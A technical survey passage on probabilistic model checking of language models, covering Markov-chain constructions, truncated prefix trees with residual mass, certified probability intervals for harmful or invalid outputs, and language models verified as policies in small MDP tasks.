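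A window state no longer contains text that has dropped out, and the requirement can depend on that text. If the user confirmed the deletion long ago and the confirmation has left the window, the state doesn't record that the agent asked, so the engineer has to add a yes-or-no variable for it. Dropping the oldest token is one possible rule. Bradley and Vigneaux note that a system with a full window needs some substitute prompt that fits. A product that replaces old text with a summary has a different chain. Zekri and colleagues exclude recurrent networks, an older design that carries information forward from the entire history, because they have no window, but the prefix tree covers them without any change.

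Because the chain has finitely many states, its long-run behaviour can be studied. Zekri and colleagues prove that their chain has a single stationary distribution, which means that the long-run frequencies of its states do not depend on the prompt. In their tiny model, the chain settled into these frequencies after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. They suggest that convergence explains why language models sometimes repeat themselves in a loop, but this doesn't follow, because a chain with stable long-run frequencies can keep moving at random among its states.

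The guarantee on the speed of convergence is also far too weak for a real model. It depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. There are T^K full windows, so for GPT-3 this probability is at most about 10^−9628, and the guarantee gives no useful bound for any text that anyone will ever generate.

Long-run properties are mostly uninformative for verification. If generation never stops and every token always has a positive probability, the window chain will eventually visit every text that fits in the window. The probability of "eventually harmful" is then 1 for every model. A useful question needs an end token or a limit on the number of tokens. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the conditions under which a similar chain has a single stationary distribution. One condition is that every context can eventually lead to every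 other, which top-k sampling can break by removing transitions.

Later papers have mostly adopted the construction for other purposes. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, uses it to support the view that language models match statistical patterns and do not reason. The construction is too general to support this by itself, since any program with finite memory and random draws is a finite Markov chain.

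### How large the tree is

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a horizon of five steps (perhaps four words of text), there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², complete paths. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the last step needs no separate runs. But the model still has to process every prefix with up to four generated tokens. There are about 10¹⁸ of these, and processing them at a million per second would take about 33,000 years. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives almost ten times as many paths.

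The computation is large because the prefixes form a tree. Each text has its own probabilities for what follows, so the model checker can't reuse results from one text for another. If the next token depended only on the last one, all texts ending in the same token would have the same probabilities for what follows, and the model checker could compute them once. Boyd and colleagues give the work for such a chain as the number of steps times the square of the vocabulary size. That is about 5 × 10⁹ operations here, which an ordinary computer does in seconds.

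The calculation can stop along a path as soon as the outcome is certain. In the small example, "ask" and "delete" determine the outcome at the first step, so only "look" needs a second step, and the chain has 7 states instead of 13. With a real vocabulary, stopping early reduces the number of states very little. If two tokens out of 32,000 determine the outcome, the number of undecided five-step paths is only 0.03% smaller than the total.

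Most of these paths are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of realistic contexts of K tokens as T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size and b is the typical number of plausible next tokens. Even if b is only 3, a window of 2,048 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 10^981 contexts. Implausible texts also have small but nonzero probabilities, so a model that omits them needs some way to account for their total probability.

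### Merging texts that mean the same

Treating texts with the same meaning as one state would shrink the tree, but the result might not be exact, because such texts may have different labels or different probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. When Storm merges states, the result is exact because the tool first establishes that the states match in both respects.

Suppose the agent starts its reply with "I'll check" with probability 0.15 and with "Let me check" with probability 0.05. It then deletes the file without asking with probability 0.3 after "I'll check" and 0.1 after "Let me check". The two openings together add 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the probability of failure. If the engineer merges them and uses the continuations of "I'll check" for both, they add 0.06 instead. With the continuations of "Let me check", they add 0.02. A weighted average of the two sets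 of continuations would give the right total, but the engineer would have to compute both sets, so merging would save no work.

Real models react to such differences. Gross and colleagues took the opening "The player won because" and replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock". Using a reduced version of the tree, they computed how likely the next three tokens were to lean towards male terms. The probability was much higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". These words are only loose synonyms, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats two equivalent sentences. Højer points out that training does not force a model to give logically equivalent contexts the same next-token probabilities, and proposes measuring how far apart those probabilities are.

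Such a measurement could in principle bound the error. Suppose that after every possible continuation, the next-token distributions for two merged texts differ by at most 0.01 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens). Over 100 tokens, the probabilities of failure could then differ by as much as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Checking the assumption would also mean going through every continuation, which merging was supposed to avoid. Merging is safe when we know without measuring that the texts have the same probability of failure. For example, all texts in which the failure has already happened can share one state.

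### What access the method needs

To build the chain, an engineer must be able to submit any prefix, including a half-finished answer, and get the probability of every possible next token. Open-weight models allow this because anyone can download and run them. Gross and colleagues used such models, including Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral.

With a closed commercial model, access to token probabilities depends on the provider's interface. A provider can offer them for one model and withhold them for its successor, so the engineer has to check the exact version in use. The engineer also needs to know whether the probabilities already reflect temperature and truncation, because applying those settings twice would produce the wrong chain.

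A partial list of probabilities is sometimes enough to build the exact chain. If an interface returns the 20 most likely tokens and the product uses top-k sampling with k at most 20, the list contains every token the product can choose. Rescaling the top k probabilities to sum to 1 gives the exact transition probabilities. Under plain sampling, the same list leaves some probability unassigned at every step. If the interface returns only text, the engineer can estimate the probabilities by requesting the next token many times, but the resulting chain is approximate.

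## Truncated chains and the probability they leave out

The full prefix tree for a real vocabulary is too large to build, but a tool can build the part that the model is most likely to reach. The total probability of everything outside that part is called the residual mass. The requirement may hold or fail anywhere in the omitted part, so a result from a truncated chain means little unless we know how large the residual mass is and how the tool counted it.

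### Keeping the likeliest tokens

At each prefix, LLMCHECKER, the program by Gross and colleagues, keeps tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k of them. It sends the probability of all other tokens to an extra "rest" state, where the run stops. It repeats this after each kept token, up to a fixed horizon, and passes the finished chain to Storm.

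With α = 0.8 and k = 2, the small tree of the file agent becomes:

```
start
├── ask      0.7
│   ├── delete   0.6
│   ├── look     0.3
│   └── rest     0.1
├── look     0.2
│   ├── ask      0.5
│   ├── delete   0.3   failure
│   └── rest     0.2
└── rest     0.1
```

The only failure left is "look" followed by "delete", with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability of failure in the full tree was 0.16, and the missing 0.10 comes from runs that start with "delete", which truncation removes first because it is the least likely first token. The residual mass is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21.

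Gross and colleagues justify the cut with a measurement on 153 prompts. For the Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had an average combined probability of more than 90%, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the largest residual mass possible for the given α and number of tokens, assuming that the k limit never stops the selection early.

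| Query | Model | α, k, tokens | States | Reported probability | Possible residual mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text leans towards male terms | BERT | 0.8, 15, 5 | 11 | 0.0000 | 0.67 |
| | Gemma-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 94 | 0.0000 | 0.67 |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 16,913 | 0.0020 | 0.67 |
| | Genstruct-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 28,528 | 0.0224 | 0.67 |
| | Llama 2-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 188,108 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
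| | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 | 0.67 |
| Text is close to a copyrighted one | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Text has positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 185 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| | Llama 2-7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 690 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Readability always above a set level | Gemma-2B | 0.6, 3, 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 | 0.99 |
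| | Llama 2-7B | 0.6, 3, 10 | 20,953 | 0.0000 | 0.99 |

The same limits can produce chains of very different sizes. BERT's chain has 11 states because only one token reached the threshold at each of the five steps. Mistral-7B spreads its probability over many more tokens, and its chain for five tokens of text took about six hours to build and another seven to load and check.

### What a result of 0.0365 leaves open

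For Mistral-7B, LLMCHECKER reports a probability of 0.0365 that the five tokens after "The player won because" lean towards male terms. The real model can produce every run counted in this figure with the same probability, so the true value is at least 0.0365.

If the k limit never stops the selection early, the kept tokens have a total probability of at least 0.8 at each step. After five steps, the chain covers at least 0.8⁵ = 0.328 of the probability, which leaves up to 0.672 unexplored. If all the unexplored text leaned male, the true probability could be as high as 0.0365 + 0.672, or about 0.71. That value is implausible, but the settings don't rule it out.

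The k limit probably did stop the selection early. The published numbers of states and transitions imply that the tool kept an average of about 12 tokens per prefix. This is close to the limit of 15, so the tool must often have reached it. The explored share may therefore be even smaller than 0.328. Storm could have computed the exact residual mass as the probability of reaching the rest state, but Gross and colleagues don't report it.

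The residual mass also affects comparisons. The corresponding figure for female terms is 0.0030, and Gross and colleagues conclude that the model has a male bias. Male-leaning outputs are twelve times as likely in the explored text, but the unexplored text has enough probability to reverse the order. In the copyright test, even if the k limit had no effect, Gemma-7B's true value could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.74 and Gemma-2B's from 0.06 to 0.47, so the ranges overlap. Gross and colleagues correctly state that their results are exact for the bounded process.

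One check suggests that truncation sometimes makes little difference to the result. When Gemma-2B generated two tokens with α = 0.9, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but changed the male-terms result only from 0.004 to 0.005. The check used a single prompt and a very short horizon, and even the larger chain may have left out 19% of the probability.

### Unexplored text and "always" queries

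LLMCHECKER scores each state's text, for example for sentiment or readability, and queries refer to these scores. The rest state has no text, so it gets a placeholder value. A query's answer can change a great deal depending on whether this value meets the query's requirement.

In the file example, the true probability of "always no failure" is 0.84. If the rest state counts as safe, every run that ends there satisfies the query, and the truncated chain gives an upper bound of 0.94. If the rest state counts as a failure, the chain gives a lower bound of 0.73. For "eventually a failure", the same two choices give a lower bound of 0.06 and an upper bound of 0.27. An engineer can therefore get both bounds by running the query twice, once with each label on the rest state.

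A numerical placeholder makes this choice easy to overlook. If the placeholder is 0, the query "the score is always above 10" counts all unexplored text as a violation, while "the score is always below 10" counts all of it as acceptable. Gross and colleagues don't give the placeholder's value, so a reader can't tell whether their readability result of 0.0158 is a lower or an upper bound. The settings for that query guarantee only that the chain explores at least 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the probability. The published state count is also odd, because 3,906 is exactly the number of states in a five-step tree with five branches at every step, but the stated limits were three tokens and ten steps.

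Researchers working on truncated chains in other fields have dealt with this by adding a third truth value. *Model Checking CSL for Markov Population Models* (2011) lets a formula be true, false or unknown in a state. For long-run probabilities, the lower bound includes only the probability of the states where the formula is true. The upper bound adds the probability of the unknown states and an upper bound on the probability of being outside the truncated model.

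### The certified interval and its proof

The same group at Simula Research Laboratory later used the residual mass to give a formal guarantee. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) builds a chain that keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. Outputs that finish normally end in a success state, and other runs end in one of three stopping states. "Low probability" covers the dropped tokens and any prefix whose own probability has fallen below 0.0001. "Invalid" covers text that breaks the rules of the output format, and "truncated" covers runs that reach the length limit of 20 tokens.

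Suppose the requirement applies to finished outputs, and call the probability that the chain reports for it the found probability. The theorem then says

found ≤ true ≤ found + low probability + invalid + truncated

where the last three terms are the probabilities of ending in each stopping state.

To prove it, we can follow any finished output of the real model through the chain token by token. Either the chain contains the whole output, or the output leaves the chain at some first point and enters a stopping state. A run never leaves a stopping state, so each output belongs to exactly one of these groups.

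The chain uses the model's probabilities without rescaling them, so each output in the chain has the same probability as it does in the model. The probability found from the chain is the total probability of its outputs that meet the requirement. The true probability includes these outputs too, so it can't be lower.

Any other output that meets the requirement leaves the chain at some point. The outputs that leave at a given point have a total probability of at most the probability of reaching that point times the probability of the branches dropped there. The chain sends exactly this amount to the stopping state. Even if every output that left met the requirement, the true probability would exceed the computed one by at most the total probability in the three stopping states, which proves the upper bound.

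For failures in the file example, this gives an interval from 0.06 to 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.27, which contains the true value of 0.16. Sometimes part of the residual mass can't affect the answer. After "ask", no continuation counts as a failure, so the 0.07 that the chain drops there can be excluded, which lowers the upper bound to 0.20. Spieker and colleagues use the same argument to remove the "invalid" term when the requirement is a good outcome, because once a prefix breaks the format rules, no later token can make the output valid.

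Verification researchers used such bounds before anyone applied them to language models. *STAMINA* (2019) describes a PRISM-based tool for chains with infinitely many states. The tool generates the probable states first, cuts off the unlikely ones and reports a lower and an upper bound. It explores more states if the user wants a narrower range.

### Lower bounds on successes and on failures

Suppose a chain covers 90% of an agent's output by probability, and every output in it is harmless. The chain then gives a lower bound of 0.90 on the probability that the agent is harmless and a lower bound of 0 on the probability that it is harmful. Claiming that the agent is harmless with probability at least 0.90 is cautious, because further exploration can only raise that figure. But it would be reckless to claim that the probability of harm is 0, since it could be as high as 0.10.

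A safety claim needs an upper bound on the probability of failure. One such bound is 1 minus the total probability of the outputs known to be good. In the truncated file example, the good outputs that were kept have a total probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.73, so the probability of failure is at most 0.27.

A lower bound on the probability of failure can still prove that a model is unsafe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search part of the tree of possible outputs and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, they proved a harmful-output probability of at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful outputs. Such a search can't certify that a model is safe, however long it runs, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain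 any amount of harmful text. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, found that models with identical refusals under greedy decoding differed about a hundredfold in bounded harmful mass, the total probability of harmful outputs inside a truncated tree.

### Narrowing the interval

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds with a program that always explores the most probable unresolved prefix next. The program adds the probability of acceptable outputs to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of violations from the upper bound. It can stop at any time, and the bounds will still be valid.

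For the file agent, one run of the model gives the probabilities of the three first tokens. If the program can label a prefix as soon as its outcome is certain, it labels "delete" a failure and "ask" safe, so the probability of failure is between 0.1 and 0.3. A second run, on "look", gives the exact probability, 0.16. In a similar example with shell commands by Wadhwa and colleagues, early labelling saves three of eight model runs and lowers the upper bound on the probability of acceptable output from 0.91 to 0.83. At their threshold of 0.9, this changes the verdict from undecided to risky.

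They also prove that this order is the best possible for exploring every prefix with a probability above some tolerance, such as 0.001. A prefix is never less probable than its extensions, so taking the most probable prefix first reaches all of these prefixes without running the model on any others. The probabilities of prefixes of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of each length can exceed 0.001. Over 32 tokens, this means fewer than 32,000 runs of the model, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

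Reaching the tolerance doesn't guarantee a narrow interval. If a model spreads its answer evenly over 2,000 wordings, each has a probability of 0.0005, and a search with a tolerance of 0.001 resolves none of them. This happens with real refusals, which a model can phrase in many ways. In one test, 301 of the reasoning passages written by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse, but the program could certify the answer as safe after only one of them and left most of the others undecided.

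Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on prompts written to provoke failures, with 300 prompts for each task and answers of up to 32 tokens. They call a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of acceptable output is below 0.9, and safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9. A wide interval is therefore enough to classify a prompt if it falls entirely on one side of the threshold. For toxic language, Gemma-3-12B's average interval was 0.031 to 0.317, and 281 of the 300 prompts were risky. For insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts per model remained undecided.

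Another approach is to build a truncated chain and then restore some of the dropped branches. It draws on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a tool looks for a failure in a simplified model, checks whether the real system could produce it, and adds detail to the model if it could not. Spieker and colleagues borrow this idea but choose what to add by probability. In each round, their program restores the five most probable dropped branches and checks the chain again. In the file example, it would first restore the initial "delete", which would raise the lower bound on the probability of failure from 0.06 to 0.16. Restoring "ask" after "ask" would then reduce the upper bound from 0.27 to 0.20, and restoring "look" after "look" would reduce it to 0.16.

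### A planning model with perfect test accuracy

Spieker and colleagues applied their method to a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. The input is a description with six features, such as the part's geometry and tolerance, and the output is a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. There are only 7,840 possible inputs and 53 tokens. The model has eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data. The researchers built 37,554 chains, one for every test input of each version.

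| Training data | Test accuracy | Average verified success | Share of inputs with verified ordering of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.576 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 0.705 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 1.000 |

The version trained on 15% of the data got every test case right, yet its average verified success is 0.907. These figures are compatible because test accuracy measures only the plan that greedy decoding produces. Verified success is the probability that a sampled run ends in a complete, well-formed plan that the chain contains. The remaining 0.093 is the probability of entering the low-probability state, where the plans may be good or bad. It is therefore an upper bound on the average failure rate, and the true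 average success is between 0.907 and 1.000.

For the version trained on 70% of the data, the researchers lowered the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% on 200 inputs, and average success rose from 0.9746 to 0.981. They call the remaining 1.9% irreducible and attribute it to valid alternative plans that are each very unlikely. But the chain leaves those plans out, so it can't show that they are valid. "Irreducible" is also too strong. With 53 tokens in the vocabulary, the tokens dropped at each prefix have a total probability of less than 53 times the threshold. Low enough thresholds would therefore recover nearly all of the missing probability, although the chain would grow.

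Restoring dropped branches helped most where the interval was already fairly narrow. The researchers ran five rounds of restoration on 50 inputs per version. For the version trained on 30% of the data, the median low-probability mass fell by about a quarter, from 0.048 to 0.035. For the version trained on 1%, it fell only from 0.929 to 0.919, because the mass was spread over so many branches that restoring a few made little difference.

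The last column of the table concerns a rule that the model's designers did not explicitly train it to follow. A plan must start with exactly one shape-giving operation, and all finishing operations must come last. For each input, the model checker computes a lower bound on the probability of a correctly ordered plan. Population coverage at a chosen level is the share of inputs whose bound reaches that level, and varying the level gives a coverage curve. At a level of 0.90, the version trained on 30% of the data is the first to cover more than 90% of the inputs.

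Coverage computed in this way can't exceed the true coverage, because an input that passes with its lower bound would also pass with its true probability. From the 10% version onwards, the chains contained no badly ordered or malformed plans. All the missing probability could therefore belong to well-ordered plans, so the upper bound on correct ordering is 1 for every input. The true coverage of the 10% version may be anywhere from 0.252 to 1. The steep rise in the table shows that the later versions are easier to certify, but it may or may not reflect better ordering.

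When a chain contains a violation, the method can find the most probable one. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so the researchers give each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability and use a standard shortest-path algorithm. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the algorithm found a plan that begins with grinding, a finishing operation, and has a probability of 0.0035. The accuracy test could not have found this plan because greedy decoding would never produce it.

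### Coverage at higher temperatures

The researchers repeated the calculation at five temperatures. For the versions trained on 30% and 70% of the data, ordering coverage stayed at or above 0.97 up to a temperature of 1 and fell sharply at 1.3. They conclude that temperatures up to 1 are the certified safe range.

Above that range, the verified probability can fall even if the model still follows the rule, because the truncated chain can leave out more probability at higher temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1 the most likely token has probability 0.97 and 30 others have 0.001 each. Those 30 are below the 0.5% threshold, so the chain leaves out 0.03 of the probability. At temperature 1.3, the most likely token falls to 0.87 and each of the others rises to about 0.0044. They are still below the threshold, but the chain now leaves out 0.13. This single step brings the verified probability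 below 0.90, even if all 31 tokens lead to correctly ordered plans.

Spieker and colleagues also attribute the loss to probability that falls below the threshold. The lower coverage shows that the interval has become wider. To show that violations have become more common, they would need to find that the lower bound on badly ordered plans had risen, or lower the threshold and see what the dropped branches contain.

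A lower temperature can make a weak model useful. If a correctly ordered plan has probability p, the chance of getting at least one in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises with p, so a lower bound on p gives a lower bound on the chance. For the version trained on 1% of the data, the average probability that ten samples at temperature 0.5 included a correctly ordered plan was 1.00 after rounding, compared with 0.52 at temperature 1. A program can check the order of operations and pick a plan that passes. But a correctly ordered plan may still be the wrong one for the part. Even with perfect selection among the ten, the probability of getting the correct plan was 0.56, compared with 0.47 for greedy decoding.

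### Complete molecules and valid molecules

The second study used a much larger GPT-2 model, with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens, which writes molecules in a text notation called SMILES. A complete string can still describe an impossible molecule, such as one in which an atom has too many bonds. The researchers gave the model 200 short beginnings, such as a single carbon atom, and used the chemistry program RDKit to label each complete string as valid or invalid. The certified interval rests on the assumption that these labels are correct.

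The chains had 13,150 states on average, and building one took about eight minutes on a laptop. For 90 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. Across these 90, the probability of generating a complete string averaged 0.248, and the probability of generating a valid molecule averaged 0.084. About two-thirds of the complete strings, by probability, were therefore chemically invalid, which a check for completeness alone would not reveal.

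However, these figures describe only about a quarter of the model's output. The remaining 0.75 is spread over the three stopping states. Truncation at the length limit had an average probability of only 0.018 across all 200 prompts, so roughly 0.73 must have gone to dropped branches and to strings that broke the format rules. The researchers don't say how much went to each, and the interval depends on that split. The probability of a valid molecule is close to 0.084 if nearly all of the 0.73 went to strings that broke the format rules, but it could be above 0.8 if nearly all of it went to dropped branches.

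The truncated chains for the other 110 prompts contain no valid molecule. Spieker and colleagues write that the model never produces one for these prompts, but the outputs left out of the chains could include one. For 94 of these prompts, the chain contains complete but invalid strings, and for the other 16 it contains no complete string. The finding that 181 of the 200 prompts can lead to a complete but invalid molecule does hold for the full model, because one example with a positive probability is enough to prove it for each prompt.

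### When the deployed decoder makes the same cut

So far the chain has described a model that can choose any token. Many products instead use top-k or top-p sampling, which drops the unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the chain makes the same cut and also rescales, the dropped branches are impossible in the product too, so there is no residual mass.

For the file agent with k = 2, this chain gave the earlier figure of 0.083, which is exact for a product that uses k = 2. Without rescaling, the same cut gave 0.06, which is only a lower bound. The certified interval of 0.06 to 0.27 also covers this product, because rescaling never lowers the probability of a kept output, so the good and bad outputs in the chain are both at least as likely as before.

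The checker has to cut off tokens in exactly the same way as the sampling software. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. With α = 0.7 and k = 2, LLMCHECKER's rule keeps both, because they sum to 0.7. Software that applies top-k before top-p rescales them to about 0.71 and 0.29, so top-p sampling at 0.7 keeps only the more likely token.

Matching the decoder removes the error from dropped tokens, but a horizon shorter than the product's answers still leaves out any tokens beyond it. The tree also remains large, since with k = 40 there are about 10¹⁶ possible outputs after only ten tokens.

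## A language model as the decision-maker in a known environment

For many agents, the wording of a reply matters less than the action it triggers, since many different replies may all make a robot turn left. If an engineer already has an MDP of the agent's environment, the states can be situations in that environment instead of texts, and there may be only a few dozen of them. The language model acts as the policy, choosing an action based on a description of the current state. The open choices therefore belong to the agent, rather than to the user as in the earlier MDP of the file agent.

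### From a policy to a Markov chain

Suppose that in state s the policy picks action a with probability π(a | s), and that the environment then moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The probability that both happen is the product of the two. Several actions may lead to the same next state, and the agent takes only one of them, so the products add up:

P(s′ | s) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

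These probabilities define the induced chain, the Markov chain that results from fixing the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example. At position A, an agent chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while "down" leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The agent therefore moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

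The formula assumes that the policy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. If the policy is also deterministic, one action in each state has probability 1, and the sum has a single term.

### How the tool builds the chain

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply this to language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their tool takes an MDP written in PRISM's language, a language model, a PCTL requirement and two pieces of ordinary code: an encoder that turns a state into a prompt, and a parser that turns the language model's reply into an action.

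One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling through one of four holes. The tool starts at position 0, in the top left corner. The encoder inserts this number into a fixed prompt that explains the rules, lists the holes and asks for one of four directions. If the model answers "RIGHT", the tool looks up where this action can lead in the MDP. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves right with probability 1/3 and slips up or down with probability 1/3 each. The border blocks the upward slip, so the agent stays where it is. The chain now has transitions from position 0 to itself, to the position on the right and to the one below. The tool then queries the model at the two new positions and continues until no new states appear. Finally, it passes the chain to Storm.

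The chain contains only states that the policy can reach, so the tool doesn't query the language model about any others. The tool uses only the language model's replies, so the method does not depend on the model's size or design.

If the language model's reply contains no valid action, the parser either returns a default action or raises an error. The verified system therefore consists of the language model, the encoder, the parser and the default action, and changing any of them can change the result.

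### Results on three small tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five small open-weight models and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Besides Frozen Lake, the tasks were driving a taxi without running out of fuel and trading without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of each failure, with the number of states in the induced chain in brackets.

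| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

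On Frozen Lake, four of the language models did barely better than an agent that picks every direction at random, which falls into the water with probability 0.986.

Mistral's result of 0 means that it stays out of the water, but it also never reaches the frisbee. Its chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven. Under the rules of the game, an agent can stay within four positions and avoid every hole only if it remains in the top row and always answers "up", which makes it slide left and right along the border forever. That chain has ten transitions, the same number as in the published results. The requirement "not in the water until at the frisbee" would have shown this failure, since Mistral meets it with probability 0.

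The other zeros need the same caution. A trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt. In the taxi task, the prompt mentions the position, the fuel and the gas station but no passengers, so a low risk of running out of fuel is no evidence that the taxi would complete a job. Every language model's taxi chain also has as many transitions as states, so each state has exactly one successor. The taxi therefore follows a single fixed route, and its probability of running out of fuel can only be 0 or 1.

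For DeepSeek-R1's taxi, the tool recorded two faulty actions in a chain of six states. If these came from two different states, a third of the decisions came from the default, and the verified 0 partly reflects the default.

The language models took up most of the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on Frozen Lake, compared with three seconds for Gemma 3n. Gross and colleagues present the experiments as a demonstration that the method works and did not try to find the best prompts.

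### A fixed seed gives one policy

The tool queries the language model for an action once in each state and assumes that the reply would be the same on every later visit. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed to make this true. The result is then exact for one deterministic policy, but most products sample a new reply each time.

Suppose an agent works for 20 steps, and at each step a freshly sampled reply leads to a dangerous action with probability 0.03. In PRISM's language:

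```
dtmc
module agent
  step : [0..20] init 0;
  danger : bool init false;
  [] step<20 -> 0.97:(step'=step+1)
              + 0.03:(step'=step+1)&(danger'=true);
  [] step=20 -> 1:true;
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F danger ]` gives 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46. If the language model happens to give a safe reply in every state with the chosen seed, the dangerous transition disappears from the chain, and the model checker computes a risk of 0. The first answer is correct for an agent that samples a new reply at each step, and the second is correct for an agent that always uses that seed.

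Repeating the verification with many seeds and averaging the results does not generally solve the problem. If the agent is in the same state at all 20 steps, 97% of seeds give a risk of 0 and 3% give a risk of 1, because with a fixed seed the agent chooses the dangerous action either every time or never. The average is 0.03, far below the correct value of 0.46. If the agent passes through 20 different states and its seeded choices in them are independent, the average is 0.46. That independence is doubtful, because a fixed seed may supply the same random numbers for every prompt.

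### Fresh sampling at every visit

Gross and Spieker had already dealt with random choices in policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their method reads the probability of each action from the trained network, expands every action with nonzero probability, and weights the transitions with the formula above. They compared it with an older shortcut that follows only the most probable action in each state.

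In Crazy Climber, a game in which a climber must avoid falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1. The policy may still be fairly careful at each step, because the query had no step limit and even a small risk accumulates. The risk of 0.03 per step in the 20-step example would also approach 1 over enough steps. In two other games, including one where the query covered only the first 100 steps, the reported probability was the same with both methods.

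The full calculation needs more states and more time. In Crazy Climber, the chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states and the time from about two and a half minutes to 22 minutes. In all the tests, the sampled policy could reach as many states as were reachable without any policy, so expanding only the reachable states did not reduce their number. The same will usually happen with a language model under plain sampling, because every valid reply has a positive probability.

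A language model also gives probabilities for tokens rather than actions, so π(a | s) is the total probability of all replies that the parser turns into action a. This is a reachability probability in the prefix chain that starts from the state's prompt. It is easy to compute if the model can answer only with a single token, but very hard if the model reasons at length first.

Researchers who train language models as agents often use a simpler definition. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the probability of each permitted action's name and rescales these values to add up to 1. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024) points out that this favours short names, because every additional token lowers the probability. The paper therefore averages the log probability over the tokens or words in the name.

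These definitions can give different risks. Suppose the model writes "delete" with probability 0.03 and "ask first" (two tokens) with probability 0.36, and the parser treats every other reply as a request for confirmation. With the parser, the agent deletes the file with probability 0.03. Rescaling the probabilities of the two names to sum to 1 gives 0.03 / 0.39, or about 0.077. Averaging over tokens first replaces 0.36 with its square root, 0.6, and gives 0.03 / 0.63, or about 0.048. The verifier has to use the same rule as the deployed agent.

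In 2025, Gross and colleagues could not build the sampled version because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, did not give access to token probabilities. Ollama can now return log probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens, according to its documentation page *Generate a response*. The software catalogue pkg.go.dev gives the maximum as 20 tokens per position. This may be enough for one-word answers, but longer replies would need a truncated chain with its residual mass.

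### Writing the policy down once

A fixed policy is less of a restriction if the product uses one. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, has a language model write the weights of a small neural network, which then makes all the decisions. The network gives the same action whenever it receives the same state, so anyone can reproduce the verified result. The guarantee covers the network, and the language model is not used after it writes the weights.

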